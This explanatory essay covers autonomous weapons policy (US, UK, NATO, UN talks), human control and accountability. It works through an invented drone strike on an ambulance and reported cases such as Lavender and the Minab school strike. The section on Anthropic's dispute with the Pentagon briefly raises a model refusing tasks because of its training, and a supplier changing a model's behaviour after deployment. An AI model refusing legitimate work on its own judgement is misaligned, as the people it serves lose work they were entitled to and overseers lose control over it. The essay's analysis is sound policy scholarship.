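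In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that an "appropriate" level of human judgement is a flexible standard, and that the right level can vary with the weapon, the setting and even the function within one weapon. It also distinguished judgement from manual control. The standard doesn't require a person to approve each shot or steer the weapon. An officer who decides where, when and why to send a drone could satisfy it even if the drone then picks which truck to hit.

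Her judgement still needs a basis, so the directive calls for rigorous testing in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request operator input. Trained people must be able to understand the controls, and commanders must use the weapon with appropriate care and in line with the law of war.

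The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft loses its communications link, it must not select new targets. This rules out designs in which an enemy could cause the weapon to select its own targets by jamming the radio.

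Most new autonomous weapons need two senior reviews in addition to the ordinary process. The under secretaries for policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research in the second review, before fielding. The deputy secretary may waive the senior reviews for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

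Several kinds of system are exempt from senior review, and others fall outside the directive altogether:

| System | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | No senior review |
| Supervised weapon defending a crewed ship or base against incoming missiles or drones | No senior review |
| Supervised weapon defending a deployed uncrewed vehicle against objects | No senior review |
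| Autonomous jammer that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No senior review |
| Cyber tools | Outside the directive |
| Unarmed robots and software that isn't part of a weapon | Outside the directive |

The exemption for defending ships and bases makes sense for a gun such as the Phalanx, which fires at objects arriving within seconds. The exclusions for software matter more in a mixed team. The directive would not cover the Army's planned hacking agents, though other rules might. It also would not cover a program that ranks targets on the officer's laptop, even though the ranking could determine which truck she attacks. A drone that needs her click before every attack might count as semi-autonomous and not require senior review, even if she clicks within two seconds each time.

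Congress has tightened its oversight but hasn't changed the standard or specified how much human judgement is appropriate. A law it passed in December 2024 requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the directive.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the definitions need an update because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The new Autonomous Warfare Command is moving ahead. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the leaders of the Pentagon's Project Agincourt issued guidance two months after Hegseth proposed the command. The command doesn't itself change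 the directive, but it will probably bring reviewers more systems to classify.

### British and NATO policy

The UK covers more of the team with one set of rules. Its Ministry of Defence issued *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936) in November 2024. The rules apply to AI across defence, including both office software and weapons, so they would cover a British ranking program. They put into practice five principles the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer for responsible AI.

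The ministry requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It opposes systems that operate without meaningful human involvement throughout their lifecycle. The lifecycle includes design, testing and use, so a British officer may be able to rely partly on limits that engineers built into the weapon years earlier. POST summarises the policy as "meaningful human control", which sounds stricter.

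British policy, like the American standard, lets the amount of human involvement vary with the situation. But the American directive sets rules for weapons, with named reviewers and listed exemptions, while JSP 936 applies to any AI system and starts from its ethical risks.

NATO's principles are more general still. The allies adopted six in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and mitigation of bias. Responsibility means that people use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and that a human remains clearly responsible. Governability includes being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The allies have promised to follow these principles, but each applies them through its own law and procedures. The principles don't settle, for example, whether an off switch on the ground is enough for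 a drone that has lost its radio link.

### Meaningful human control

British campaigners introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It has no agreed legal definition. Supporters generally mean that a person must know enough about the target, the surroundings and the weapon to make a real decision, and must be able to limit what the weapon does. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude nominal approval, such as clicking to accept every proposal without looking at it.

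The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in protecting the victims of war, supports human control of autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the ICRC called on states to act now to preserve that control. The Stop Killer Robots campaign also wants a binding treaty to require it. Austria told other governments in September that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons.

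Others accept that humans matter but don't want that wording to become a new legal standard. Russia's delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law but wanted each state to choose its form, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war.

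Türkiye gave a more detailed position on the last day of the expert talks, according to a United Nations transcript. Its delegate supported a text that refers to "control and human judgment", on the understanding that these words set no legal standard beyond existing law. Türkiye also doesn't read them as requiring constant, direct control, or as preventing a machine from acting within limits a person authorised earlier.

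| Who | Preferred wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Whether a person considers each target |
| UK | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | How much the context can reduce involvement |
| ICRC and Stop Killer Robots | "Meaningful human control", as binding law | How much control is meaningful |
| Russia | Human control, in a form each state chooses | Nearly everything about its form |
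| Türkiye | "Control and human judgment", under existing law | Whether the words add anything |

Critics object to a legal standard of "meaningful control" partly because it is vague. A court might read it as requiring a person to watch every engagement, which would rule out defences that fire too fast for a person to monitor. But the term "appropriate" is at least as vague, and it leaves more to the state using the weapon. The direct oversight that Hepworth and colleagues want to replace is stricter than what many supporters of meaningful control ask for, so part of the disagreement is about a version of control that few supporters defend.

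### From principle to rules for targets

States have tried to turn these phrases into rules in UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that lets them add protocols on particular weapons. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

An important dispute was whether human control is already a legal duty. The December draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair moved the idea from the part on existing humanitarian law to the part on duties specific to LAWS. States already owe any duty that is part of existing law, but a state can more easily refuse one that appears only in a new instrument it hasn't joined.

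By July 2026 the draft included more practical detail. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC praised the draft's measures for human judgement and control, its testing requirements, and its ban on using LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. In the ICRC's view, control is meaningful partly because the machines are predictable and reliable. An officer who can switch off a drone has little control over it if she can't tell what it will do.

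The ICRC also wanted two rules that go beyond existing law. One would ban LAWS that target people. It argued that a machine would struggle to recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and that police or criminals might later use the same weapons.

The other rule would restrict LAWS to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military object however it is used, whereas a civilian bus that can become a lawful target by carrying troops regains protection when it goes back to carrying civilians. At the bridge, this rule would let the officer send a drone to find and attack enemy tanks by itself, but not farm tractors that had been towing ammunition that morning.

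The restriction is attractive because it is testable. It would be much easier to measure how often a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank than whether its operator exercised meaningful control. But even a drone that identified tanks perfectly could carry out an attack that caused disproportionate harm to civilians, for example if the tank were beside a school.

### What the experts agreed in September

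The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September 2026, so the US and Russia accepted it. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But the US, Russia and others had insisted on cuts. The report no longer mentioned design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of the weapons. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced some of the changes at the last minute.

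Ambassador in den Bosch, who chaired the talks, defended the result as a compromise. His summary still includes measures to reduce risks at different stages of a weapon's life, and a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and likely effects. That requirement partly overlaps with predictability, but is harder for engineers to measure.

The description of what counts as lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) may be the most useful part for mixed teams. It depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The chair also explained to the group when a person has chosen the targets. Soldiers who identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it have selected a specific group. If they name only a class of targets and the machine determines which objects to attack, naming the class does not exclude the machine from the description.

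If the officer sees three trucks on the drone's camera and orders the drone to attack those three, she has selected a specific group. If she instead permits attacks on "any uncrewed military vehicle on this road before dusk", the drone selects the targets. On the chair's reading, this advance authorisation wouldn't exclude the drone from the description of LAWS, even though she set a place, a time and a type of target.

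The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon makes the same distinction, as it also depends on whether a target group is specific. Governments may still apply similar wording differently, because they can disagree about how specific a group must be.

### The votes in New York and Geneva

On 29 October 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, voted on a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on LAWS. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for it and nine abstained. The US, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. A General Assembly resolution can show how isolated its opponents are, but it doesn't oblige them to negotiate.

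At the CCW, a single objection can block a decision. Before the November review conference in Geneva, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed 15 days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028, leading to a draft protocol. A group of seven countries wanted to go faster, with 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that governments instead gave the expert group two years to draft an international instrument. They will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The US preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law covers the technology. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel among the opponents.

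The Swiss hosts called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. Both reactions are fair. The group can now draft an instrument rather than just list elements for one, but two years of drafting may still produce only non-binding guidelines.

A treaty has considerable support among states. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument during the conference. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 that favoured negotiations. The two counts use different criteria, so they don't show that 22 governments changed their minds.

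The convention's rules give the opponents more leverage than their numbers alone would. Its most recent protocol dates from 2003. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere and get a stronger treaty sooner, but perhaps without the countries that build many of the weapons. China hasn't clearly sided with either camp. In September its delegate supported continuing to develop rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

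### What the US and China said

Presidents Trump and Xi also directly discussed human control of AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump described agreement on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

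A written text would matter because "involved" could describe very different arrangements. A general who approves a campaign plan is involved in every strike that follows, and so is an officer who checks each target. The two governments were more precise in November 2024, when the American written account of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi recorded their shared view that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement covers only one decision in warfare, but officials can tell which decision it is.

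### May a supplier set limits of its own?

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has also tried to set limits. It sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger security.

Anthropic's condition on weapons was stricter than American policy, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that meet its requirements. The dispute is therefore about who should set such limits. The government can argue that elected leaders and the law should determine how the military fights, and that a howitzer's manufacturer has no say in where it is fired. A supplier can reply that it knows where its model is unreliable, and that it doesn't have to sell its work for every lawful purpose.

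The reply about reliability is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A model might be very good at searching through millions of messages, and the objection would then be to the surveillance itself. That objection is a moral and political judgement. A company may act on it when choosing its customers but can't present it as a technical limit.

Software also gives its maker influence that a howitzer's maker lacks. A customer can break a contract clause that forbids a use, but a model may refuse the task because of how its developers trained it. A supplier that controls updates might also change the model's behavior after the military has come to depend on it. The government's security argument applies most strongly to updates and least to the contract clause.

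In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

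These cases concern how the government may treat a supplier that insists on limits. They don't establish that every such limit is improper, and the government and a supplier could still agree on one. If they do, the officer at the bridge needs to know before the battle whether the limit is only a contract term or could also make her program refuse an order.

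## Who is accountable when a machine agent causes unlawful harm?

Contracts, directives and off switches can all fail, and a drone may then kill people whom the law protects. "Who is accountable" can mean whom a court can convict, who has to pay, or whom it is fair to blame. The tests differ, so a state may owe compensation for a strike even if nobody is guilty of a crime.

### Five kinds of accountability

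Criminal guilt belongs to individuals and usually depends on what they knew and intended. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor must normally prove that the accused meant to cause the harm or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events, so carelessness isn't enough. In October 2015 an American strike on a hospital in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people, as Crootof (2026) recalls in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that none of them knew they were attacking a hospital. Military law also has lesser offences, such as dereliction of duty, for which carelessness can be enough.

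Command responsibility makes superiors guilty for failing to deal with their subordinates' crimes. A prosecutor must show that the superior had real control over the people who committed the crime, knew or should have known about it, and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime.

A state is responsible under international law when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. It is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even if no individual soldier is guilty, and it owes reparation for the harm. States often pay without admitting fault. In 1996, the US agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner, but it did not accept legal liability.

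Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer whose product had a defective design, left the factory with a fault or came without a proper warning. US weapons makers have unusual protection. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a contractor generally escapes liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Families of the airliner's passengers sued both the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in 1992 because they arose from combat.

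People can deserve moral blame without a court ruling. They deserve it to the extent that they could have foreseen the harm and could have acted differently. Several people can deserve blame for the same event.

### An ambulance on the road

In this invented case, the officer at the bridge authorises a drone at dawn to find and attack military trucks on the road until noon. A corporal launches the drone, watches its camera feed and two other feeds, and can press a button to cancel any attack. At ten o'clock an ambulance approaches with mud over its red cross. The drone's software classifies it as a military truck and displays a warning while the corporal is looking at another feed. Five seconds later the drone starts its dive, after which nobody can cancel the attack. The strike kills the ambulance driver and a patient.

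The developer's tests had shown that the software mistook 1 in 1,000 clean ambulances for military trucks, but 1 in 20 muddy ones. The developer gave both figures to the defence ministry. An official there wrote a two-page summary for units in the field and included only the figure for clean ambulances.

The corporal didn't know that the drone was about to hit an ambulance and didn't want it to, so he committed no war crime. His control was only formal, because he had five seconds to notice a warning on one of three screens. If he had been watching football on his phone, a military court might convict him of neglecting his duty.

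The officer intended to destroy military trucks, which is lawful. She chose the road and the hours but not this vehicle, and she had never seen the figure for muddy ambulances. Command responsibility doesn't apply, because the corporal committed no crime and a drone can't commit one.

That result is awkward for Hepworth and colleagues' proposal that officers should command machines much as they command subordinates. If the law treated the drone as her subordinate, she would answer for its "crimes" only if she should have known about them and failed to act. If the law treats the drone as a weapon, she answers directly for how she used it, which is a stricter rule and gives her more reason to ask about mud before she launches.

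The developer knew both figures but had no say in the attack. A victim's family could argue that a weapon is defectively designed if it misidentifies one muddy ambulance in 20. In the US, the developer would probably escape liability because it had disclosed the danger and the claim arose from combat. If it had hidden the danger, it would lose the disclosure defence but might keep the combat defence.

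The state's position is the weakest. The officer and the corporal are its soldiers, and the drone is their equipment, so their conduct is easy to attribute to the state. The state can be responsible without any individual being guilty, but only if it broke a rule. Its ministry knew about the muddy ambulances and could have warned units by adding one line to a summary. Not doing so looks like a failure to take feasible precautions, which is a breach. There might be no breach if the ministry had passed on every figure and the officer had kept the drone on the ground in wet weather, but a freak fault had still sent it into an ambulance.

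| Who | Knowledge | Intent | Control | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporal | Didn't notice the ambulance | None to harm it | Five seconds to cancel | No war crime; perhaps a lesser offence |
| Officer | Only the figure for clean ambulances | To destroy military trucks | Chose the road and hours | No war crime; no command responsibility |
| Developer | Both figures | None to harm civilians | Designed the software | Probably protected in the US |
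| Ministry official | Both figures | None to harm civilians | Chose what units would read | Moral blame; perhaps discipline |
| State | Both figures | Not needed for this breach | Acts through its officials and soldiers | Responsible for poor precautions |

The official who left out the second figure probably deserves the most blame, although debates about autonomous weapons seldom mention anyone in that job.

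Small changes in the facts would fill some of the gaps. If the corporal had recognised the red cross and let the drone dive anyway, he would have had knowledge and some control. If the officer had heard about the accident and sent out the same drone on the next wet morning, she could no longer have pleaded ignorance.

Repeated use also changes what she knows. Suppose she has seen both figures and 60 muddy ambulances will use the road over the next month. If each faces an independent risk of one in 20, the chance that the drone attacks at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. She then knows that it will almost certainly attack at least one, though not which. Lawyers could argue about whether this counts as awareness that the harm will follow "in the ordinary course of events", but it is hard to call the result an accident in the moral sense.

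### The responsibility gap, step by step

Some philosophers think that a gap would remain even if everyone in the chain had done their job properly. Andreas Matthias (2004) made the general argument in *The Responsibility Gap*, which deals with machines that learn. Robert Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots*. Together, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behaviour.
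2. Nobody can fully predict or control a machine that learns and makes its own choices.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold its designers, operators or commanders responsible for those choices.
4. The machine can't be responsible either. Sparrow's reason is that it can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.
5. There are no other candidates, so nobody is responsible.
6. A force may fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, so it should not use such machines.

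Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers. A child makes choices that a commander doesn't fully control, but isn't mature enough to take full responsibility for them. He also argues that designers who warn users about a weapon's limits pass responsibility for the risk to those users, which fits the developer in the ambulance case. He was writing about machines far more capable than any that armies had in 2007.

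How predictable the machine is depends partly on how it is engineered. If the developer stops the software from learning before soldiers receive it, tests can show how often it goes wrong. The ministry could then have predicted attacks of this kind, even though nobody could have predicted the attack on this particular ambulance. That is often enough for ordinary blame, since we blame a drunk driver even though he doesn't know whom he will hit. The claim that nobody can predict the machine is stronger for an agent that keeps a memory and revises its own goals during a battle, which is the kind that worries Davidovic.

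### Replies to the argument

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens reply that a person of high enough rank could agree in advance to answer for whatever a deployed machine does. They deny the first premise, that responsibility requires prediction and control. A minister who resigns over a department's mistake accepts responsibility in a similar way.

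Voluntarily accepting responsibility for a drone's actions works better as a basis for resignations and public explanations than for criminal guilt, because agreeing to take responsibility doesn't give a person criminal intent. The acceptance must also be free. A captain whose superiors order her to use the drone hasn't freely accepted much responsibility, so the person who signs for it should have the power to stop it from being flown.

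Another reply is that people can share responsibility. In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility*, Marcus Schulzke (2013) argues that developers and several levels of command each control part of what an autonomous weapon does, and should answer for that part. In his view, the fact that no single person controlled the outcome does not make it unfair to hold any of them responsible.

Sharing the blame seems right in the ambulance case, since the ministry official, and possibly the corporal, did something wrong. But if five people had each acted reasonably and the drone still hit an ambulance, there would be no blame to share among them.

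Other writers look beyond individuals and machines and propose holding the state accountable. In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should answer for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons even when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Victims could then claim compensation from the state. Sparrow could object that compensation from taxpayers does not make any person answer for a death, and a rich state might come to treat the payments as a running cost.

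Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller dispute the final premise instead in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They argue that the important moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, especially to civilians. People accept that a well-built bridge may occasionally collapse with nobody to blame, if engineers kept the risk tolerably low. The comparison is weaker for people who never benefit from the weapon, such as the patient in the ambulance.

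| Reply | What it denies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders accept responsibility by deploying | That responsibility requires prediction and control | Criminal guilt, and commanders who had no choice |
| People share responsibility | That someone must control the whole outcome to be responsible for any of it | Cases in which nobody was at fault |
| States are liable | That individuals and machines are the only candidates | Whether payment is enough, and who enforces it |
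| Fair risk matters more than blame | That someone must be responsible for each death | What risk is fair to civilians |

There is a real gap in criminal law, which depends on knowledge and intent, but the argument is less convincing about accountability as a whole. State responsibility covers many of the same cases, where the difficulty is often that a government refuses to investigate or pay.

### The moral crumple zone

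Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people blame the nearest human for the behaviour of a system over which that human had little control. That human becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame and protecting the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

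One of her cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Police had concluded that the driver was watching a show on her phone, so she wasn't blameless. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person to stay alert for hours while a machine drove, and people are bad at staying alert that way.

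The corporal is in a similar position. An inquiry could truthfully report that the screen displayed a warning and that he failed to press the button. A fairer inquiry would show the same three feeds to 20 other trained corporals. If 18 of them also missed the warning, the fault would lie mainly with whoever gave one person three screens to watch and five seconds to react. If only two missed it, the corporal would bear more of the blame.

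The crumple zone is almost the reverse of the responsibility gap, since somebody does take the blame. The same strike can produce both, because a court-martial may convict a corporal even if philosophers conclude that nobody was fully responsible.

### Agency spread across people and machines

The ambulance strike is an example of the "distributed agency" that *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) describes. The developers' training pictures determined what the software classified as a truck, the officer chose the road, and the software picked the vehicle. The question of who "really" made the decision has no good answer, because no single decision covered all three steps.

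This describes causes better than it assigns blame. The drone contributed a great deal to the ambulance driver's death but can't deserve any blame for it, so its "share" of the blame should go to the people who gave it that role.

Davidovic's 2026 standard requires a person's judgement to form part of the explanation for a strike. The ambulance strike would probably fail, because nobody judged that this vehicle was military. Investigators applying this standard would examine the minutes before the attack. The proposal by Hepworth and colleagues, also from 2026, relies on judgements that the officer and the engineers made earlier, so investigators would look at the months of testing and training before the drone arrived. An inquiry into the ambulance strike would need both kinds of evidence, since the five-second warning and the missing test figure each contributed.

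### Lavender

In the two best-known reported cases, software helped people choose targets, so neither is a pure example of a weapon selecting a target by itself.

The first is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. Yuval Abraham (2024) described it in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the software scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects early in the war. The army approved its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that the software was right about 90% of the time.

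One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said that superiors at times allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

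If the officers' account is accurate, the case shows little sign of a responsibility gap, because someone measured the error rate and someone senior decided to accept it. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were not militants, although forces did not necessarily attack everyone listed. The superiors wouldn't have known which names were wrong, just as the officer at the bridge couldn't know which muddy ambulance her drone would hit. A court might treat that as intent, recklessness or neither, but the machine's unpredictability would be a poor defence.

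The person who had 20 seconds to review each name is an obvious candidate for a moral crumple zone. That person formally approved the target, but others had set the pace, the acceptable error rate and the permitted number of civilian deaths.

If the military's account is accurate, responsibility is more conventional, because each analyst had a duty to verify the target and would be accountable for failing to do so. The two accounts disagree about facts that computer records could settle, such as how long analysts spent on each name and what else they opened before approving it.

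### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The exact toll is unsettled. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts it at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while KEYT reports the Iranian state media figure of 168 children and 14 adults.

The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard (IRGC). Those buildings were a lawful target, according to Just Security. Commercial satellite images suggest that walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

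The US has come close to acknowledging the strike without formally accepting responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and in June Trump said that "mistakes are made" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

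In September, a UN fact-finding mission went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the US carried out the strike and committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and had acted recklessly, which "went beyond mere negligence". Lotz reports that American officials did not reply to the mission's requests for information and meetings. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the mission also concluded that Iran's government had committed crimes against humanity against its own people, so it was not simply taking Tehran's side.

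"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. As Torpey reports it, the finding also attributes recklessness to the United States, whereas a court would have to attribute it to a person. CNA notes in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) that the mission cannot bring criminal cases.

### What officials told the press about Minab

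Much of the public information about the causes comes from unnamed officials. Torpey summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review blamed bad intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on Maven, the Palantir software that marks possible targets. American databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility. Staff entered it into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

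An analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, treats the missed note and the disconnected systems as the two central failures.

Officials disagree about whether staff received warnings about old intelligence. Some told Bloomberg that Maven's users expected it to flag stale records, although it isn't clear why they thought it would. But three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for "expediency", even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained such alerts (The New Arab, 2026, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). Both accounts may be true if the alerts were in a different program or if only some staff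 saw them. The difference matters for blame because ignoring a warning is much closer to recklessness than wrongly assuming that a computer would give one.

The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had also shrunk by about 90%, Torpey reports, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the school. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One person working all 24 hours without sleep to check them would have had about 86 seconds for each, though planners could have checked some before the war.

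Early accounts tended to clear the software of blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites unnamed sources who blamed people, and notes that reviewers with only old information had little reason to doubt the target. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report carried by Oman Observer, explains that officers are expected to check older data against newer imagery.

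### What Palantir and Anthropic said

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting deficiencies in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies.

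The new features suggest that the check was technically possible, but not that the older version was defective. American courts generally don't accept a later improvement as proof of an earlier fault, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make improvements. For a product claim, it matters more whether Palantir had told users plainly that Maven did not look for stale records. If users relied on a check that didn't exist, the problem may have been a missing warning, poor training or both.

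Anthropic's role is less clear. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, acknowledged in June that he did not know what part Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Amnesty International USA quotes him as maintaining that any use was within the company's limits because "a human made that final call, not Claude". A source close to the company told Channel 4 News that Claude did not draw up target lists (*Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*). The Oman Observer similarly reports that Claude worked with Maven but did not directly create targets. The Decoder, however, cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

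Amodei's reply answers whether the military broke Anthropic's rules, but it doesn't settle whether the human had the time and information to make a real decision. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window for reviewing targets. If an organisation points to the human's final decision whenever something goes wrong, that person becomes the crumple zone, taking the blame even when others contributed.

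### Where the Pentagon's findings are

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and an official blamed the delay since then on failures that went back years and involved many layers (KEYT). On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

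In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would limit Hegseth's travel money until he released the report, according to Amnesty International USA. Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

By September, officials had told Bloomberg that the report had been almost complete for months. The Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The report was still unpublished more than three weeks after the elections on 3 November.

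### Applying the tests to Minab

The idea of a responsibility gap doesn't fit the Minab strike well, because no account suggests that a machine did something its makers couldn't have foreseen. Torpey identifies the weapons as two Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly to places that people have picked. If a program received an old record and treated it as current, that behavior was predictable.

State responsibility is the easiest to establish. In *Iran*, Human Rights Watch (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions, and the public images and website support that view. Criminal guilt is harder to establish because it depends on what individuals knew. A planner who believed that the whole block was a naval base lacked the intent to attack a school. A planner who read a warning that the record was years old and approved the target anyway might have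 been reckless. Recklessness is enough for some offences, but not for most under the Rome Statute.

Under Davidovic's standard, a person's judgement probably does form part of the explanation, since someone had once classified the site as military. This result is odd because that judgement was out of date. Her standard would therefore need to cover how recent a judgement is as well as whether one exists.

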